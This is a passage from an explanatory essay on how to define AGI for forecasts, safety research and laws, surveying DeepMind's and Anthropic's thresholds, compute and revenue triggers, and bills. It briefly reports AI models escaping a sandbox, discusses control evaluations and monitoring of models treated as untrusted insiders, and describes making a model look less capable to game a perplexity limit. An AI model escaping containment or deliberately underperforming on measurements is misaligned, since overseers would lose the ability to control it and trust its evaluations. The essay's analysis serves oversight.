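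The questions could also stay open long after the event. A language model's training text probably includes far more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders usually can't inspect it, so a model could answer every SAT question correctly and still not qualify. Under the Ferrari requirement, an AI that did every desk job in the world would not count as general until somebody connected it to robot hands nimble enough to assemble the model car.

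The details of the pass mark can matter just as much. Another Metaculus question requires a Turing test of at least two hours, with expert judges and expert human contestants. But the AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human contestants. With five human contestants, those judges need to rate it above only one of them. The AI could still pass if the other half of the judges correctly picked it out as the machine, which is three times as many as would do so by guessing.

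### Writing the question

A vague prediction can be made checkable later, but it is easier to write the question properly at the start. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined "powerful AI" precisely enough to check Anthropic's forecast, then gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

Suppose two colleagues disagree about whether AI will be "as good as professionals at most office work" by the end of 2030. They first have to agree on what event that phrase describes. They could require a single system to do at least as well as the median professional on at least 90% of office tasks, weighted by the hours people spend on them.

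Next, the colleagues need evidence that will exist in 2030. An existing benchmark may be out of date by then, and a convenient measure can miss what they care about. The AI Futures Project tracked how much the public was thinking about AI with a survey, which showed no increase even though AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. The project now wonders whether it chose the wrong measure. The colleagues could instead pay for a new test of 200 tasks, drawn at random from official job descriptions and kept secret. As in GDPval, professionals in each field would compare the AI's work with a human's without being told which was which.

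The test conditions should match what an employer could buy. The system gets the same tools as the professional and one attempt at each task, with no human help. It can't cost more than the professional's fee. A different cost limit could change the answer; the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, allows five times the cost of human labour.

The forecast needs one deadline for the system and another for the evidence. For example, the system must be on sale by 31 December 2030, and the results must be published by 30 June 2031. Full dates also prevent a common misunderstanding, because "by 2028" can mean by the start of the year or by the end.

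The colleagues could name three judges in advance, none of whom works for an AI company or has money on the result. The judges would decide by majority vote whether the test followed the rules.

Finally, they need a rule for unclear cases. With 200 tasks, a system whose true success rate is 90% will usually score between 86% and 94%, so a narrow pass or failure is weak evidence. If the score falls in that range, the testers could draw another 200 tasks and use the combined result. If nobody runs the test, perhaps for lack of funding, the question should be void, because resolving it as "no" would reward the pessimist when the system was never tested.

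The same six decisions produce economic and relational versions.

| | Capability | Economic | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | One system matches the median professional on 90% of office tasks | AI does more than half of the office work that US employers paid people to do in 2025, measured by 2025 wages | In at least five of ten named office jobs, most large US employers let AI make 80% of decisions without prior approval |
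| Evidence | Blind comparisons on 200 secret tasks | A survey of 5,000 randomly chosen employers | An audit of the 20 largest employers for each job |
| Conditions | Same tools, one attempt, no human help, no higher cost | AI gets credit only if people spend less than a tenth of the time they spent on that work in 2025 | The arrangement has lasted six months, and human approval counts only if the staff catch most errors that auditors plant |
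| Deadline | On sale by the end of 2030 | Work done during 2030 | In force at the end of 2030 |
| Judge | Three named people | A named survey organisation | An auditor both sides accept |
| Unclear cases | Test again if the score is 86–94% | Leave out work that employers no longer need | Replace an employer that refuses access with the next largest |

The economic version counts work and not unemployment, because a recession could put millions of people out of work without any help from AI.

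The three versions are most useful together. Here are some invented forecasts from four people, all for the end of 2030:

| | Capability | Economic | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Ben | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Chloe | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| Dev | 80% | 60% | 5% |

Ana and Ben agree about the technology but disagree about how quickly employers will use it. Ben's view resembles that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to take decades. Ana and Dev agree about both, but Dev doubts that people will let AI make decisions without approval, so their answers differ only on the relational question.

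Ben and Chloe give similar economic forecasts, 12% and 15%, but for different reasons, which they could miss if they discussed only the economy. Suppose employers would hand over that much work only to a system that could pass the capability test. Dividing each person's economic forecast by their capability forecast then gives the chance they assign to widespread use if AI passes the test. This is 15% for Ben and 75% for Chloe, who matches Ana. If a system passed, Chloe should raise her economic forecast from 15% to about 75%, while Ben should raise his only from 12% to about 15%.

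## Choosing a definition for safety research

A safety team needs a warning early enough to build safeguards before anyone can do harm with a system, whereas a forecaster can wait until 2031 to find out whether the system qualified as AGI. The team also needs to know which harm to expect, because a filter that stops a user from designing a weapon won't stop a model from sabotaging its developer's research.

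Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, scores rise by 2 points a month, and safeguards take six months to build. The team has to start building them when scores reach 68. If scores rise by 4 points a month instead, the team has to start at 56, even though the model still becomes dangerous at 80. Anthropic's first safety policy called for this kind of margin, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that some of its early tests weren't designed to establish one, and that it couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

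### Preparing for Exceptional AGI

Google DeepMind has built a research plan around a capability threshold. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They picture Exceptional AGI (Level 4 on the scale of Morris and colleagues, the 99th percentile of skilled adults), but only as an illustration. Different harms require different abilities, so the researchers don't think any single level marks where the risks begin.

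The choice of definition still affects what researchers study. If a system outperforms 99 out of 100 specialists, very few people can check its work. Shah and colleagues therefore prioritize *amplified oversight*, in which AI helps people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge flaws in each other's answers that the judge would have missed. A team preparing for Emerging AGI could rely mostly on expert reviewers.

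The plan also depends on five assumptions about how AI will develop.

| Assumption | What follows for safety research |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using today's general methods | Work on safeguards that fit current training |
| AI will not stop at human level | Use AI to help supervise AI |
| The timing is uncertain, but powerful AI could arrive by 2030 | Prefer safeguards that a company could introduce quickly |
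| AI may speed up AI research | Use AI to speed up safety research too |
| Ability will not jump unless computing or research effort does | Test safeguards on each generation and postpone remote dangers |

The last assumption doesn't guarantee much time. Even if ability rises smoothly with computing and research effort, it could rise very fast in calendar time if AI multiplies the research effort.

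Shah and colleagues divide the risks into misuse by people, misalignment (AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intent), honest mistakes, and structural risks that no single person or system causes. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and postpone work on superintelligence and on *goal drift*, in which a model's goals change because of what it learns while working.

One reason for postponing work on goal drift was that AI seemed poor at learning on the fly. They cited the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of that skill and advised researchers to keep watching it. Seventeen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This weakens the case for waiting, though it doesn't show that goal drift has begun, because a model can learn the rules of a game without changing its goals.

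To guard against misuse, DeepMind tests models for particular dangerous abilities under its Frontier Safety Framework and calls for safeguards when it finds them, whether or not the models qualify as AGI. When Shah and colleagues wrote their paper, AI had already found at least one previously unknown flaw in real software, although it was far from matching the best specialists at most tasks.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

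Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. None of them refers to AGI.

| Danger | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | AI that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
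| Sabotage by AI | AI that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act alone and covertly |
| Automated research | AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons, energy or AI |

Each threshold specifies a harm, which makes it easier to choose a response. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic could make this distinction without deciding whether the model was AGI.

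Even a specific definition can be hard to apply, as the threshold for automated research shows. For now, Anthropic tests it only for AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

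Doubling the speed means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the speed means an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling each researcher's output might speed up progress by much less.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out increasingly required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 wasn't close to replacing its researchers and hadn't caused the required acceleration. Its public risk report in August said that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the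 overall factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is supposed to give an early warning, while the risk is still low.

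The evidence didn't give a clear answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate as about twice the earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't do much to narrow this range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

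A threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertainty. If a team thinks there is a 45% chance that progress has doubled, it would do nothing under the rule "act when it is more likely than not", but it would act under the stricter rule "act unless we can rule it out". A safety team should usually prefer the stricter rule when the burden of responding is small compared with the harm it could prevent. At this threshold, Anthropic's plans include keeping detailed logs of its AI development and researching stronger security, which would be worth doing even if progress had not doubled.

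In November Anthropic again decided that its newest model had not crossed the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputed this, citing METR's estimate. It agreed that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for new biological weapons, but objected that Anthropic hadn't made clear what test result would have changed its mind. Researchers who replace "AGI" with a specific danger still need a pass mark and an independent judge.

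Thresholds for particular dangers also cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. A system that meets a general definition of AGI can do almost anything people do, so it may be able to cause harm in ways those thresholds don't cover. Meeting the definition is therefore a reason to look for new dangers, though it doesn't identify them.

### Reliance and attachment

Anthropic's sabotage threshold is partly relational, because it depends on how people use the model. If two companies use the same model but only one lets it help train its successor, the threshold may apply only at that company. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside major AI companies, where a model could affect both how its successor is trained and the evidence that the successor is safe.

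Researchers who use a relational criterion would study this kind of reliance wherever people use AI. They would ask who acts on the AI's advice without checking it, and whether an organisation could still do the work if it switched the AI off. A team that used self-sufficient AI as its milestone would also watch who controls the power stations and chip factories.

Social criteria focus on how people respond to a system. Suppose a companion chatbot can't write software or plan a project, but thousands of lonely people talk to it every night and some trust it more than their doctor. It is far below any capability threshold for AGI. Researchers would have to follow its users for months to learn whether it harms them, because testing the chatbot alone can't measure their attachment to it.

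DeepMind's plan leaves out much of this. Shah and colleagues treat *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over society to AI, as a structural risk outside the scope of their paper. They reasonably note that addressing such risks often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone. But a lab that studies only the risks it can fix itself may overlook harms that its products help cause. *Unsocial Intelligence* gives a similar warning about tests that leave out the social setting.

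### General ability from many agents

AI systems can also delegate work to each other. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general ability may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is AGI by itself. The paper calls this *patchwork AGI*.

In their example, a coordinating agent divides up the work of producing a financial report. One agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and another writes code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could produce alone.

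Suppose each of these four agents succeeds at its own part 95% of the time and at each of the other parts 5% of the time. Working alone, an agent would complete all four parts about once in 8,400 attempts. If the agents each do their own part and lose nothing when they hand over results, they succeed 81% of the time. A tester who examined them one at a time would correctly conclude that no single agent could write the report, but would miss that the group usually can.

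Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists. Shared technical standards already help agents exchange information and use each other's tools. The network's ability could grow gradually or rise suddenly when someone adds a better coordinator. There might therefore be no clear moment when AGI arrives, and perhaps no single company would be responsible for noticing it.

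Tomašev and colleagues suggest that observers track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do, how often new combinations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. They also count a network that includes people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hire humans only for narrow jobs.

To make these networks safer, they propose four layers of protection:

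- market rules, such as identities that link every agent to a legal owner, and deposits that an agent forfeits if it acts maliciously or negligently
- minimum safety standards for each agent
- monitoring of the whole network, with independent human overseers
- laws on liability, along with insurance and international standards.

Ideally, the market rules would keep the agents separate from the open internet and the real financial system, but that would be hard to arrange now. Companies already sell agents that book appointments on ordinary websites, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), on which the proposal builds, warns that agent economies may arise spontaneously and with open boundaries. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to check a high volume of agent actions, and that many of their proposed measures still need development.

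Their prediction about how AGI will arrive is weaker than it was in 2025. They argued that models' skills were patchy and that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. Astra can reportedly work for 12 hours with a 50% success rate, and a leading model can now attempt every part of the financial report itself. A single model may therefore achieve general ability before a patchwork of specialists does.

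Their point about testing does not depend on that prediction. Developers also run many copies of the same model as a team, which may do things that one copy can't. Shah and colleagues accept that if a dangerous ability arose from several components working together, safeguards on a single component would not be enough.

A definition that covers groups of agents also needs a different human baseline. Four human analysts can write a report that none of them could write alone, so comparing four agents with one analyst would be unfair. A contract should probably compare the agents with a human team of similar size or cost. A fair comparison matters less to a safety team, because a harmful ability is just as harmful if a human team also has it.

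### Capability and power

Safety researchers can also study the access that people give AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who fear AGI confuse a system's capability with this access, which determines the system's power.

Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both capabilities and powers that someone has to grant. The capabilities include proving unsolved theorems and writing excellent novels, and the powers include acting on the internet, ordering materials and giving directions to people. A model that can prove any theorem but can only print text for one mathematician has great capability and little power.

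Narayanan and Kapoor think people can withhold power from AI, however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to avoid deploying AI without adequate supervision, and want regulation to reinforce this where necessary. On this view, safety researchers should study permissions, supervision and workplace design more than whether a model is AGI.

The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable system may gain power that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped their sandbox. A system's power therefore depends partly on its capability relative to the strength of its controls. The people who choose those controls can't determine how well they will work against an untested model.

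The two sides recommend some of the same work. Shah and colleagues want developers to treat a model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring it even if they have trained it to be safe. They propose *control evaluations*, in which a team tries to make a model cause a harmless stand-in for real damage, to test whether the safeguards prevent it. These tests measure capability and controls together. The remaining disagreement is about how long such controls will keep working as models improve, and whether companies will maintain them when competitors don't.

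Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, but that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to pursue its own goals, but it is also more useful to a criminal. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, although alignment doesn't have to do so in principle. A safety team therefore has to consider who controls the AI as well as how much power it has.

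Narayanan and Kapoor want an early warning for one kind of capability, AI that improves itself in a self-reinforcing cycle. They point out that AGI definitions don't capture this, since a system could be AGI without being close to such a cycle, or the reverse. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an attempt at such a warning.

### Whether AGI should guide research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is a bad goal for the whole field. They name six existing problems in AI research that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

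| Problem | What goes wrong | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word but not a goal | News stories that repeat claims about AGI uncritically |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to refute | Calling a model's skill with images "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present value judgements as purely technical | Universal intelligence |
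| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives select a goal that lacks merit | Chasing top benchmark scores |
| Generality debt | Researchers use "generality" to postpone decisions about what a system should do | Papers that rely on the word without defining it |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have little say | Defining AGI by $100 billion in profits |

Generality debt is especially serious for safety because nobody can test a system under normal operating conditions if its developer says it will work in any conditions. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it is supposed to carry. Bad science matters for a similar reason, since no result could disprove a reassuring claim like "This model is not AGI" unless someone specifies a test for AGI.

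The arguments over Astra showed that the illusion of consensus is real, but a published definition can largely fix it. The goal lottery is a weaker objection to AGI in particular, because companies would chase benchmark scores under any popular goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use examples and argument to support their claim that AGI makes these problems worse, but they don't compare fields that have such a goal with fields that don't.

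The problems of values and exclusion also affect narrower goals. Shah and colleagues write that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe, but their paper doesn't propose a way to do this. Anthropic's thresholds are much more specific than "AGI", but the company wrote them, judges whether its own models have crossed them and decides what evidence the public can read.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and include more disciplines and affected communities when choosing those goals. For example, they suggest distributing computing resources more evenly instead of devoting most of them to AGI. Safety research could benefit from this variety, because a lab that studies only Exceptional AGI may neglect chatbots that harm lonely people now. A psychologist may also notice that harm sooner than a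 programmer would.

They also consider the objection that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They accept that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the problems by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. But they argue that a single unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the word is now so hyped that even careful definitions will add to the hype. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better aim than AGI, but it is at least as vague, and people who agree with it may still disagree about what to build.

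A shared idea of AGI can still help researchers organise their work. DeepMind's plan has thirty authors who work on subjects from computer security to the inner workings of models, and imagining the same level of AI ability helps them see how their work fits together. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that strong consensus can be crucial, as in coordinating a response to climate change. Several companies are trying to build AGI, whether or not it is a good goal, so safety researchers have a reason to prepare for it together.

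A safety team can prepare for AGI without wanting it. A shared definition can help its members plan to the same standard, just as a city's engineers may design walls, pumps and drains for the same once-in-a-century flood. But the team also needs separate thresholds for the dangers it expects. The city likewise orders evacuations based on the water level at each bridge, without waiting for a flood of that size.

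## Choosing a trigger for laws and public oversight

A legislature takes longer to revise a threshold than a safety team does, and people who break its rules can face fines or prison. A legal trigger therefore has to let a company tell whether a rule will apply before it trains or sells a system. Outsiders, such as regulators or judges, must be able to check the trigger. It should also be hard to evade through changes that leave the danger the same.

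A rule triggered by "AGI" would give companies little advance notice of when it applied and give courts nothing to check. OpenAI's own president left open which of three models had crossed the line. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the term, using substitutes such as computing power, revenue and the way people encounter a system.

### Computing power as a stand-in for ability

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This resembles a definition of AGI but doesn't compare models to people, and ordinary language models meet it. Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this test compares models with each other,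 a model could in principle drop out of the group just because better ones appeared.

A developer can't know how its model will compare before training it, so the Act also presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

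It is easy to tell in advance whether a training run will cross a compute threshold. If 100,000 chips each do 400 trillion useful operations a second, they reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days, and a developer has to arrange for that many chips before training starts. An inspector can compare the developer's compute figure with its chip purchases and electricity bills.

A weakness of using compute as a trigger is that it measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains one model, then two years later trains a slightly smaller one using methods that make each operation three times as effective. The second model could be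 more capable even if training it took fewer operations.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 billion | 500 billion |
| Training text | 30 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Operations | 1.08 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Operations the older methods would need for the same result | 1.08 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup>? | Yes | No |

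The newer model should be considerably more capable, but only the older one is above the threshold. Capability can also rise after training ends, as it did when researchers changed the software around GPT-5.6 Sol for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly objects that the single model is the wrong target, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. Three models trained with 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations each could work together in one product without any of them reaching the threshold.

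A law also has to specify which operations count. Developers often train a new model partly on text generated by an older model. If training takes 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and generating that text takes another 0.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the model is above 10<sup>26</sup> only if the law counts both. The preamble to the EU's Act counts both. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention generating text for training.

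The EU partly solves the problem of capable models that fall below its compute threshold by treating the threshold as a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model doesn't belong in the stricter group, and the European Commission can add a model below it after considering evidence such as test results and the number of users. The Commission could therefore add the newer model in the table, but the developer could no longer be sure from the operation count alone whether its model was in the stricter group.

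Thresholds also go out of date, and legislatures differ on who may change them. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a federal regulator could raise the compute threshold without returning to Congress. Raising it makes sense if growing budgets push many harmless models above it. But better training methods also let developers build dangerous models with less computing, and the regulator could not lower the threshold to cover them.

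### Revenue and spending

SB 53 adds an economic trigger. Most of its duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Auditors can check this figure, and counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the rule by moving its model into a small subsidiary.

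The revenue test indicates who can afford to comply, which a law can reasonably consider, but it is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and uses it only for its own research. It would not count as a large developer because it has no revenue. A company whose revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not qualify until 2028.

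The FRONTIER Act would add a test of spending on AI development.

| Category | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developer | Over $500 million in the previous year | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over $50 million in three years | At least $1 billion in three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over $5 billion in three years | At least $10 billion in three years |

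Spending is a better indicator of danger than revenue, since training a leading model is expensive. But the bill requires developers to meet both tests, so the start-up with no customers would still escape the duties for large developers. Requiring only one of the two would cover it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier federal draft would have exempted such a company altogether, because it counted only companies with revenue above $50 million as frontier developers.

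### Rules about how a system meets people

Some rules apply to AI systems regardless of how capable they are. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers AI that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must by default remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

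This law addresses attachment, which doesn't depend on ability. It is therefore sensible that the law could cover a chatbot that can't add two numbers but would not cover a system that outperforms every chemist and never talks to the public.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers to make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is one. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. California's law likewise requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Both rules therefore contain a small social test with an average judge, much like the one Turing had in mind. Jones and Bergen's experiments suggest that operators shouldn't rely much on obviousness. (An app with "AI" in its name is a different situation from a game in which the machine is trying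 to hide.)

An operator can know in advance whether it is selling companionship, and an inspector can open the app and check for the notice. General assistants are harder to classify. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but many people use the same assistant to fix a spreadsheet and to talk about a divorce. If the developer adds memory, the assistant may become capable of sustaining a relationship, even if the developer never planned to sell one.

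### Where federal texts name AGI or superintelligence

The section of the annual defence authorisation act for 2026 that uses the term AGI most directly doesn't define it. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) created a committee of senior defence officials to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and to study whether adversaries are pursuing them. The section uses the term four times but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". An earlier proposal, the U.S. Senate's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), would have put AGI in the committee's name, but Congress called it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

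Leaving AGI undefined does little harm here. The committee has to write a report by 31 January 2027, and nobody can break the law by misjudging whether a model is AGI.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined "artificial superintelligence" in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of three characteristics. It can work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad goals, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", and it could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control. Despite the term's name, the definition is close to common definitions of AGI, because a system that only matches human performance can meet the second requirement.

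The definition leaves gaps on all five of the choices that a definition of AGI has to settle.

| Choice | What the bill specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What to count | "most domains or tasks" | Which of the two to count, and how much weight each gets |
| Comparison class | "human cognitive performance" | Average adults, professionals or the best experts |
| Threshold | "match or exceed" people in "most" | Whether 51% is enough, and how long "long stretches of time" are |
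| Test conditions | Includes AI that people could easily modify | How much modification, by whom and at what cost |
| Who decides | An Energy Department program assesses systems and advises Congress | Who formally declares that a system qualifies |

The third characteristic would be the most disputed in court. A system need only "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly" get around human control. A prosecutor could argue that any good coding agent meets this standard because it might be able to rewrite its own software. The company's lawyer would reply that the same sentence also requires "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

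The senators avoided much of this trouble by tying the duties to a compute threshold. A developer would have to take part in government testing if its system used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and would pay at least $1 million for each day it failed to comply. "Superintelligence" appears only in the testing program's tasks, such as assessing how likely it is and proposing responses, which could include nationalisation. This is a good use for a vague term, because officials learn what to watch for and no company has to guess whether it is breaking the law. If the threshold stopped working, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

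Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would attach much more serious consequences to a similar definition. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying AI that either matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

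"A broad range" is easier to satisfy than "most". GPT-6 Astra outperforms most adults at advanced mathematics, programming and many unfamiliar games, so a prosecutor could argue that it already qualifies. If the sponsors mean to ban only systems well beyond today's, the first half of their definition is too broad. The second half is closer to the danger they describe, but a company would need a reliable way to test for it, since a violation could lead to prison.

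The newer bills focus on advanced models. The July FRONTIER Act defines 22 terms, but not AGI or superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) compared a revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

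SAFE would also let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building a model. A rate is an unusual trigger because a company could break the rule with a model no better than its competitor's if it got there too quickly. The speed of growth can matter more than the level of capability when safeguards take months to build, but regulators would need an agreed scale to measure it, which they may not have. OpenAI's federal blueprint, from June 2026, would have a government centre measure how far AI is improving itself, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that key parts of the plan depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist.

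### A limit on ability and how to measure it

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of the future. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested a yardstick from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

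$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

- $N$ is the number of tokens in the text.
- $p_1$ is the probability that the model gave to the first token before seeing it, $p_2$ the probability it gave to the second, and so on.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three words of a text. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

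Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. A tester can calculate it from any text, including new text that no model has seen. It gives a continuous scale, whereas a benchmark can't mark the next limit once models score 100% on it. It also improves fairly predictably as developers use more computing power, so a company could estimate before training whether a model would cross the threshold.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

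Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks such as repairing software, can make the model much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a perplexity limit could miss the improvement. A company that had reached the limit would also have a reason to focus on reinforcement learning, because it could keep making its models more capable without changing their measured perplexity.

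Gaming is a particular danger because companies normally want high scores, but a company near a limit wants its model to look worse. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 80% every time, for a perplexity of 1.25. Its developer could halve that probability and spread the probability it removed thinly over thousands of other words. The perplexity would double to 2.5, but the model's first choice would stay the same, so a user who got only that choice would notice nothing. An inspector with access to the model's probabilities could detect and correct this trick, but other tricks might be harder to find.

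Given these objections, perplexity shouldn't be the only measure. It could still be useful alongside a compute threshold and secret tests of work, since a company would find it harder to evade all three. Somebody would also have to decide which perplexity corresponds to which limit on ability relative to people, because a model that predicts the next word better than any person may still be unable to run a three-month project.

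### Who gains, and who should choose

A narrow definition benefits the companies it leaves out. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that SB 53's sponsors answered opponents by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. A company with $300 million in revenue, for example, no longer faced the main duties. The sponsors also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

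A broad definition can benefit large companies too. A $20 billion company can hire a compliance department more easily than a start-up can, so it may welcome rules that cover both. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023. If rules apply only above a certain level of ability, companies that are behind can keep catching up while the leader waits for approval. The public gains from a broad definition if it brings dangerous systems under supervision early, but loses if regulators spend their time on harmless ones.

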